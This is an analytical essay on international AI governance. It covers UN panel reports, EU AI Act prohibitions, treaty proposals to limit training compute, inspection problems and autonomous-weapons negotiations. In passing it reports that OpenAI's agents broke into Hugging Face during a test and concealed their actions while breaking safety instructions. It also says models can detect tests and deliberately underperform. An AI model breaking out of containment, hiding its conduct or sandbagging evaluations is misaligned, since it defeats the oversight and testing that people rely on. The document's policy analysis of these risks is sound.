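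The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Members also warned that conclusive evidence of a risk may arrive only after it is too late for governments to prevent the harm. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

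Some critics thought the report was too lenient on developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who design and train it, and argued that governments would copy this omission into their policies. Salvaggio conceded that the report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. Still, if a later treaty borrows the definition, its wording may determine who has duties under that treaty.

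In September the panel published its first shorter brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) says the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. The panel produced the brief about two months after the incident, which is quick for a UN body, but it lacked the power an inspectorate might have to compel OpenAI to hand over records.

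The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a political forum, and the panel must present its findings there. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that at the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary in September. They found broad support for protecting children from AI-related harms, but governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

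The next session will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They must lead consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027. Even if the consultations succeed, governments will have only a list of shared priorities and will still be far from agreeing on a charter for an agency.

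### Could the Network become an inspectorate?

The Network already brings together government testers from several countries. To become an inspectorate, its members would have to agree on how to measure AI systems, and the measurements would have to be good enough to settle whether a state had complied with a rule. States would also have to admit foreign testers, and the states with the leading developers would have to belong to the Network.

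Agreement on measurement is the most advanced of these. Members have common principles, a guidance document and practice in running the same test in different countries. The joint exercises were useful partly because they showed how easily a change of settings can alter a score, which inspectors would need to know before accusing anyone. But members have not agreed on how to interpret results, so two institutes could get the same score on the same test and disagree about whether it showed a violation.

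Whether measurements could settle compliance depends on the rule. If a treaty banned models that can carry out a certain kind of cyber-attack unaided, inspectors who got a model to do so and kept the records would have strong evidence of a violation. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence of compliance, because the inspectors might have chosen the wrong settings, the test computer might have been faulty, or the model might have detected the test and performed below its ability. Capability tests are therefore better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance, and an inspectorate has to do both. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, since they can weigh and analyse uranium. A limit on training compute might also be easier to check than a limit on what a model can do.

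There is little evidence that states would admit foreign testers. Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models together, but they are close allies and the companies agreed to it. The Network's exercise on agents relied mostly on public test material and did not require any state to open a laboratory. Canada's proposal to withhold the most sensitive test material is sensible, but an inspectorate would need to share that material among its staff, some of whom would come from rival countries. Inspectors with access to a leading model's weights would also be a security risk.

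Institutes can test foreign open-weight models without a state's invitation once the models are released. The EU can also demand access to American models because their developers want to sell in Europe. A government with a large market may be able to get access that a treaty body could not. But neither method would reach a secret military model or one that a company used only inside its laboratory.

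Membership is the clearest obstacle. China is not in the Network, though its developers are the main rivals of the American companies. An inspectorate without China could check American, British and French laboratories but not Chinese ones, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Inviting China would also be difficult, because the Chinese government could hardly regard the Network as a neutral inspector. NIST says that the American centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will use the discussions to advocate for US interests.

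China does take part in the UN's work. Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, is a member of the scientific panel and spoke for it in Geneva about the management and reliability of AI. In *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 王 and 陈 (2026) write that Song said developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards, and that China was helping them through the UN. China also signed the declaration of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Britain, which coordinates the Network, cited concerns about national security and "global governance".

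The last two conditions are political, and better tests alone would not satisfy them. The Network is therefore unlikely to become an inspectorate just by expanding its current work. Governments would need to negotiate a treaty that gave inspectors rights of access and gave China a reason to join. The Network could still supply the inspectorate with methods and trained staff. It could also give national regulators a common standard for testing, which would help a scheme like the one Trager and colleagues proposed.

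### The American objection

In September 2025 the United States rejected the Global Dialogue in a debate at the UN Security Council and stayed away from its launch the next day. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States argued that centralised control and global governance of AI would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses of the technology.

The worry about innovation applies most strongly to a single body with binding powers. If one country adopts a bad rule, developers and researchers elsewhere can carry on and show that it was a mistake. A bad global rule would allow no such comparison and might take years to amend. The worry about authoritarian governments is also reasonable. In a body where every state has an equal vote, governments that censor their citizens would help to write the rules, and they might cite safety to justify controlling the output of AI systems.

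Supporters of a UN role reply that AI crosses borders whether or not governments cooperate. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue wrote in their summary that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, argued in Geneva that AI is too consequential to be shaped by a few. After the Hugging Face incident, the scientific panel suggested that a local failure could spread across borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

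These replies make a good case for cooperation but do not show that it must happen through a universal body. The United States already cooperates through the Network and through agreements with allies. The Center on International Cooperation, which is sympathetic to the UN process, accepts that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder. A small group that included both the United States and China might achieve more than 193 states could, although the countries outside it would have little reason to trust the result.

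The American objection is weak against what the UN has built so far. The panel cannot prescribe policy and the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, so neither amounts to centralised control. The objection is stronger against an inspectorate, and strongest against a laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Even in those cases, a narrow mandate would partly address the objection, because an agency that could examine only the largest training projects, and only for a few catastrophic risks, would have little opportunity to censor chatbots or obstruct ordinary companies. But American laboratories run many of the largest projects, so the United States would have to accept more foreign scrutiny than almost any other country.

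## Uses of AI and kinds of system proposed for prohibition

The European Union already prohibits ten uses of AI. Other governments have promised much less, while some scientists and campaigners want to stop companies from building the most capable systems. Because the EU's bans are law, their drafters had to define the limits of each one, whereas campaigners can leave their terms undefined.

### What the EU bans

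Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists these bans. Eight took effect on 2 February 2025. The last two in the table took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if the technique materially distorts behaviour and does, or probably would do, significant harm |
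| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same conditions apply |
| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face-recognition databases from the internet or CCTV | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
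| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses stay lawful |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling lawfully acquired data stays lawful, as does some police work |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Police may use it for three purposes, with approval |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Sellers of general-purpose tools can comply by adding adequate safeguards |
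| Making child sexual abuse material | The same applies, and national law may allow criminal investigation and safety testing |

Most of these bans depend on how someone uses a system and what results, so the same scoring software could be behind both a permitted decision and a prohibited one. A bank may still use AI to refuse a loan to a customer who has missed repayments, because the data and the decision both concern debt. A city would probably break the law if it moved a family down the housing list because software had judged the parents unreliable from their social media posts.

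The ban on live biometric identification has the longest exceptions. Police may scan a crowd to find a missing person or a victim of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate a suspect in certain serious crimes. They may do so only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and only in a member state that has passed a law allowing it. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. In practice this is a licensing system, and its strictness depends on who grants the approvals. A treaty could copy the wording, but the approval requirement would do little to restrain police in a country without independent courts.

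The Act also does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service may therefore be free to do some of what the Act forbids the police to do.

Companies that break these bans risk the largest fines in the EU AI Act. *Chapter XII* sets the maximum at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €3.5 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Member states write the detailed rules on penalties, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

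### A ban that depends on safeguards

The two newest bans come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which legislators adopted in July 2026 mainly to simplify the AI Act. The new bans include one on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. The same regulation postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, such as keeping technical documentation.

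Unlike the older bans, these can be broken by a company that doesn't want anybody to make the forbidden images. Suppose a company sells a general image generator that customers can reliably use to undress a photographed person with a simple request. The company violates the ban if that outcome was reasonably foreseeable and takes no significant technical modification, and the company has no adequate safeguards. It can comply by cleaning its training data, training the model to refuse, filtering the output and correcting reported misuse. A business that bypasses those safeguards to make such images itself violates the ban. The Act's duties on users do not cover people acting privately, so national criminal law has to deal with them.

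The official explanation in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus's formal title, adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The rule is therefore still a use ban, but it takes account of capability when a product goes on sale. That makes it easier to test than most use bans. Staff at an AI safety institute could send an image generator a thousand requests and count how often the safeguards failed, whereas they could not determine in a laboratory whether a city had misused a social score.

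The regulation's explanation of the scope of the two bans runs to about a thousand words. It excludes cartoons, virtual try-on apps that do not expose intimate parts, and medical simulations to which the patient has consented. Adding a caption to an existing intimate picture does not count as manipulating it, but making the picture more explicit does. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make the forbidden output less likely, so the standard will rise as techniques improve. Under the regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable given how a developer released its system, presumably because nobody can add a filter to copies of an open-weight model that other people already hold.

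### A treaty that leaves bans to its members

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, drew up the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not list banned uses. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, but it could then reject every ban and still comply.

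The convention applies fully to public authorities and to businesses acting on their behalf. For other private actors, a government can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). Norway declared that it would apply the principles to private companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

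The convention is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only the EU had ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. China and Russia have not signed.

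The EU ratified the convention in May 2026, but this will not change much inside the EU, which declared that it would carry out its duties towards companies through the AI Act. The convention could matter more in countries that have no general AI law, because it would oblige their governments to assess risks and give people a way to complain. It is a weak means of prohibiting anything, because it lets each government choose its own measures. This allowed the drafters to get signatures from governments with very different views of regulation, some of which would probably not have signed if the convention had included a common list of bans.

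### Human control over nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made the statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the statement.

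The statement is a political declaration, so neither country would break a treaty by ignoring it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose software analyses satellite data and warns a president that missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, but the software has largely determined it. Britain, France and the United States used broader wording in 2022, when they promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. Under that wording, a government would have to consider its early-warning software as well as its launch orders.

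Neither leader gave up anything he wanted by making this promise, since a president has strong reasons to keep the power to start a nuclear war away from machines, and from generals who could blame a machine for a launch. The promise is therefore fairly likely to last, but it is weak evidence of whether the two governments would accept a limit on something they wanted to do. It may still be useful, because military planners in each country can cite it when somebody proposes to automate a launch, and diplomats can build on the agreed wording.

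The nuclear powers have no treaty that keeps AI out of launch decisions. In a June 2025 report, António Guterres urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans would make any decision to use them. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, according to Bruun and colleagues. Russia and the United States, which own most of the world's nuclear warheads, both voted against it, although it did little more than arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva.

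### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual high-level meetings. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, on things AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 public figures and 70 organisations signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

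The call did not commit its signatories to a particular list, but the organisers suggested examples. Some were use bans:

- letting AI launch nuclear weapons
- letting weapons kill without human control
- using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance
- passing an AI system off as a human being

Other proposed bans concerned what a system can do. The organisers suggested banning AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, the uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure, systems that copy or substantially improve themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

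With less than a month to go, governments have reached no such agreement, and the UN's Global Dialogue does not meet again until May 2027. As co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel, Ressa and Bengio now have more influence on the official discussion than they had as campaigners, but they cannot call for a ban in their reports.

Governments have made some progress on banning uses of AI. The EU prohibits social scoring, and the American and Chinese presidents have made a statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Talks on autonomous weapons continue, but governments have not agreed to negotiate a binding ban. They have agreed on almost no limits to what a system can do. One reason is that governments know how to ban conduct and have police and courts to enforce those bans. To ban systems that cannot be shut down, they would first have to agree on a test for them, and the test would be safest to run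 before a system was finished.

### Proposals to stop superintelligence

In October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a much shorter statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. It called for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio also signed it, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The number of signatories later passed 100,000.

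The statement got such varied support partly because it left out the details that people would disagree about. It did not specify which systems would be forbidden, who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how a government would detect a secret project.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, tried to fill those gaps with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would limit the scale of AI training and stop certain research until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. People could keep using today's AI applications.

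The main articles set limits in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform during training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Developers must declare training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and accept monitoring.
- Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip from 2022, must keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

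An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. A thousand of them would reach the upper limit in about a month. Sixteen would need about five years, so the draft can leave smaller clusters unregulated. The limit is low by industry standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The draft would forbid a new training run even a tenth of that size. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks only above 10²⁵ operations, and it regulates such models without banning them.

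Another article forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The draft includes this ban because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If researchers found a way to train ten times more efficiently, a run within the limit could produce what had previously taken 10²⁵ operations. But this is the most intrusive part of the draft, because governments would have to decide which ideas in computer science people may work on. An idea that makes training more efficient for forbidden systems usually does the same for permitted ones, such as those used in hospitals.

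Using compute as the measure is a compromise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, wrote that an ideal agreement might permit dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They used training compute as a proxy because researchers did not understand AI safety well enough to say what a safety case should contain. They also expected that a future agreement might have to cover training after pre-training and the compute used to run models. Scher later helped write the MIRI draft, which sets a separate limit on training after pre-training.

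The draft has no government sponsor, and its drafters acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist. Some company leaders have been more open to the general idea than their governments. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the same meeting that he would also prefer slower progress, but he thought an enforceable agreement with rival governments would be very difficult. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China so that American companies could agree on a pace among themselves.

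At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Companies risk little by saying they would accept a universal limit while their own government rules it out, but a government that wanted to negotiate one could now quote their statements.

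### Social scoring, biological weapons and loss of control

Social scoring suits a use ban because the harm comes from an official decision, such as refusing somebody a flat or a train ticket, and the person affected usually finds out about it. They can complain, and a court can make the authority show how it reached the decision. A development ban would not work, because scoring people takes so little computing power. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. A limit on training compute would not have prevented this, because the algorithm was far simpler than a modern chatbot.

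A ban on social scoring can still fail if the government that has to enforce it is the one doing the scoring. A state that wants to score its citizens will not join the treaty, or will join and call the programme something else. The EU's conditions would make that relabelling easier, since officials could argue that the treatment was proportionate or that the contexts were related. The ban works best in countries where courts can overrule ministers.

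A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would mainly give prosecutors another charge. States already banned the weapons themselves through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and a terrorist who plans to release a virus will not be deterred by a further rule against asking a chatbot for help. A law could change the behaviour of developers, however. Following the example of the EU's rule on intimate images, legislators could prohibit the sale of any system that foreseeably and reproducibly gives serious help with a biological weapon and lacks adequate safeguards. Safety institutes already test whether systems give such help. But the rule would fail once a capable open-weight model was in circulation, because users can remove the safeguards.

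A development ban would prevent some of those models from existing, but a general compute limit is a poor fit because specialised models that predict how proteins or viruses behave can be dangerous with much less training than a general chatbot. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 therefore required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if they used more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for general models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A ban with a threshold low enough to catch every risky biological model would also stop much of the work on vaccines. Controls on the most dangerous training data, and on companies that make DNA to order, might do more good with less harm to research.

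The third case is a system that its makers cannot control. Bans on uses fail for such a system because it can cause harm without anyone using it for a forbidden purpose. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had given them a task. A rule that applies when a product goes on sale comes too late to prevent such an accident. The research exemptions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention make sense for most unfinished software, which harms nobody while it stays in a laboratory, but they are harder to justify for agents that can escape over the internet.

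A development ban at least applies at the right time, but its compute limit may well be wrong. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a system that people cannot control, and the amount changes as algorithms improve. A limit that is too high would permit the accident the ban exists to prevent, while one that is too low would forbid a great deal of harmless work. MIRI chose to err on the low side in its draft. A state could also cheat by training in secret, and how well inspectors could detect that depends on how closely they can track chips.

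Governments might more readily accept an intermediate rule that lets developers train large models but requires them to show, at set stages, that they can contain the system and shut it down, and to stop if they cannot. This would permit far more useful work than a fixed ceiling. However, it would depend on tests that models can sometimes detect and cheat on, so it would be least reliable for the most capable systems.

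### Lost benefits, vague terms and cheating

The most common objection to bans is that they give up benefits. This is a weak objection to a ban on social scoring or fake nude images, which hardly anybody would miss, but a serious one to a ceiling on training. More capable systems could help to find medicines, and a ceiling might delay those medicines until after some of the people who need them have died. MIRI's drafters can reply that existing models would remain available and that a pause, unlike human extinction, need not be permanent.

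Whether a pause is justified depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is and how long the pause would last. A one in ten chance of losing control of a superintelligent system would justify a long wait for safer methods, but a twenty-year pause would be very hard to justify if the chance were one in a million. Informed people's estimates span most of that range, and no experiment has settled the matter. The superintelligence statement makes the disagreement worse because it sets no time limit, so the ban would be permanent if scientists never reached a consensus.

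Vague terms are a problem for both kinds of ban. The EU prohibits manipulation that appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and lawyers could argue for years about how that applies to a persuasive chatbot. The European Commission published guidelines of about 140 pages on the original eight bans, two days after they took effect. Law normally develops this way, with legislators using general words, officials explaining them, and courts deciding the difficult cases. But states that distrust each other have no common court with the authority of the EU's, and each would interpret "human control" or "superintelligence" to suit itself.

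A numerical limit on training operations avoids most of those arguments. Two governments can disagree about whether a model is superintelligent, but not about whether 3 × 10²⁴ operations exceeds a limit of 10²⁴. However, the number of operations is only a rough measure of danger. A developer with a clever method could stay just below the limit and build something more dangerous than a wasteful project well above it. Negotiators therefore have to choose between a description of the danger that is hard to apply and a simpler but less accurate numerical limit. The MIRI draft uses a number for training and a general description for forbidden research, so it would still lead to arguments about definitions.

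The last objection is that states that cheated on a ban would get ahead of those that obeyed it. How much this matters depends on what a state gains by cheating. A government gains no advantage over other states by secretly scoring its citizens, so those states can keep obeying the ban. But it might gain a decisive advantage in intelligence, hacking or weapons design if it secretly trained a far more capable model. Scher and Thiergart accept that some states may see a strategic benefit in cheating, and conclude that an agreement cannot rest on goodwill.

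They also say the United States might not need an agreement for a while if export controls preserved its lead and very strong security prevented the theft of its models' weights. It could then control the most advanced development through its own laws. This approach resembles Amodei's plan and would spare American companies foreign inspection. But it would work only while the lead lasted, and it offers China nothing in return for staying behind.

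Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also argue that cheating would be irrational, because if nobody can control such a system, the country that builds it first dies with everyone else. The argument is sound if the premise is true, but it only deters governments that believe the premise. A leader who thought there was a fair chance of keeping control might take the risk, particularly after hearing that a rival was about to do the same. A country could also gain from cheating without building superintelligence, because a model slightly above the treaty's limit could be very useful to an army and still be quite controllable.

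## Autonomous weapons and the attempt to write a ban

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons has come closer to treaty negotiations than any other proposed worldwide ban on a use of AI. In September 2026 the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on elements that a future agreement could contain. In November the convention's Review Conference, which its parties hold about every five years, gave the group a two-year drafting mandate.

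Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles before a sailor could react, and some drones circle over an area until they find an enemy radar to attack. Machines can recognise missiles and radar transmitters fairly easily. Image-recognition models now let engineers build cheap drones that look for vehicles or people instead. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflict zones, although no army has deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

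### From informal meetings to a shared draft

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They met from 2014 to 2016 and then created the expert group, which began work in 2017. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* states that all the major military powers belong to the CCW, which is not true of some treaties on particular weapons. Their membership is the main reason governments have kept the talks there despite the consensus rule.

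For years the delegates disagreed about what kind of document they wanted. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists options including a treaty, a political declaration and a technical compilation of existing law. In 2019 the members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The word "instrument" was deliberately vague and could mean a treaty or something weaker.

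Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In September 2025, 42 states declared they were ready to negotiate based on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the CCW. The coalition's count of 98 in November also included states that were only open to negotiating, so it is not directly comparable.

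The UN General Assembly encouraged the talks but could not direct them. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. A year later it called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one.

### Prohibitions and restrictions

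The plan with the most support has two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and restrict when, where and against which targets armies may use the rest.

International humanitarian law determines whether a weapon's use is lawful. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take precautions to reduce that harm. A swarm of drones that attacked anything warm in a city would violate these rules and fall under the prohibition. A gun that defends a ship against missiles could comply, but states might require the crew to switch it off near civilian air routes.

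One criticism of the prohibition is that it repeats existing law, since using a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the first five paragraphs on prohibitions and use largely restated existing law, and asked for more specific bans. A general prohibition could still be useful if it also covered manufacture and sale, because governments could then act before anyone used the weapon. But each government would decide whether its own weapons could be used lawfully, and few would admit to having built an illegal one.

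The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the laws of war, has recommended a wider version since 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. The ICRC would also limit how long and over how large an area a weapon could operate, and require human supervisors who can step in.

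One argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that lawful human targets are hard to identify. A tank is recognisable by its shape, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or a policeman. A soldier can also cease to be a lawful target within seconds, by surrendering or being badly wounded. Stop Killer Robots, which shares the ICRC's position, told the expert group in 2025 that recognising lawful human targets was immensely more difficult than recognising military objects. Human Rights Watch adds that such weapons could carry algorithmic bias and would violate human dignity, an objection that better sensors would not remove.

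But enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and an army facing an infantry assault would give up a valuable weapon if it accepted this ban. The rule would also leave difficult cases, since a drone that attacks lorries will usually kill the drivers. Even so, it would be easier to apply than a general test of lawfulness, because engineers have to give a weapon a description of its targets, and an inspector who could read that description would know whether it included people.

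### The draft of December 2025 and the report of September 2026

*Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, was a provisional consensus, and no part of it was final until the whole text was. The group, officially abbreviated GGE on LAWS, adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after what Austria described as fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations. Diplomats discussed the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what they thought the group had lost.

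| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Components of an autonomous weapon | Weapons and other technology that are "functionally integrated" | Weapons and other technology "operating together" |
| What the system can do | Identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | The same, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Targets that people set in advance | Setting the target's parameters does not exclude a system | The same for categories of target, but not for specific targets that people have chosen |
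| Inherently unlawful weapons | No use; no manufacture, purchase or transfer, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Prohibitions remain, in weaker language according to Brazil |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | No use | No recognition of this prohibition, according to Brazil |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
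| Changes by the weapon to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
| Review of modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Absent, according to France |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders should give them due regard | Deleted, according to Cuba |
| Accountability | Investigations, training and a responsible chain of command | Still covered, but without practical detail according to France |

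Paragraph 25 of the report contains the working definition, which diplomats call the characterisation. To meet it, a system must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. The chair's draft covered systems that could "select and engage" a target until late 2025, when "identify" was added after a long argument. The addition narrows the definition because it excludes systems that need a person to identify each target, even if software does everything else.

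Before the report was adopted, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the paragraph covers a system based on what it can do, not on its purpose or main function. A drone that can kill is therefore covered even if its owner bought it to destroy empty vehicles. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and rejected them.

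The new exclusion for specific targets prevents the characterisation from covering every guided missile. If an officer picks out a particular column of six tanks and launches a weapon that can attack only those six, the weapon is excluded because people chose the target. If the officer launches a weapon to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, the weapon is covered because the system selects which tanks to attack. Nigeria backed the chair's proposal to insert "specific" before "group of targets", according to another United Nations transcript. Without that word, a government could have argued that "all the tanks in the valley" was a group its officers had chosen.

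The prohibitions fared worse. France and Spain were satisfied that the report kept the two tiers, whereas Cuba complained that it did not reflect them and that the group had removed prohibitions on use. Brazil complained more specifically that the report did not even recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, contains a similar rule. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but many other states think the rule binds everyone as customary law.

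Brazil also objected that the report left out the reliability, predictability and traceability of autonomous weapons, and said that all earlier versions had included them. The December draft doesn't contain those words, so at least some of the deletions came before the last-minute changes in September. But that draft still required commanders to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, which is much of what predictability means in practice.

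Governments that wanted more still thought the report was worth having. Germany called it an excellent result given the differences between delegations, and Austria considered it a solid basis for negotiations. The United States said the group had run out of time on some questions, including when to review a modified weapon.

Turkey accepted the report only after recording an interpretation that removes most of its force. It said that the paragraphs using the word "must" reflect only obligations each state already has, and that the references to human judgement and control set no new standard. It also said that nobody should treat the text as a step towards a binding agreement. Other governments did not have to accept this reading, but it shows that states can agree on a paragraph while disagreeing about whether it requires anything.

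### A network of sensors and launchers

The characterisation works best for a single machine, such as a drone with a camera and a warhead, but armies increasingly spread the same functions across many machines. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari examined such a network and found that the September wording leaves the network's boundaries unclear.

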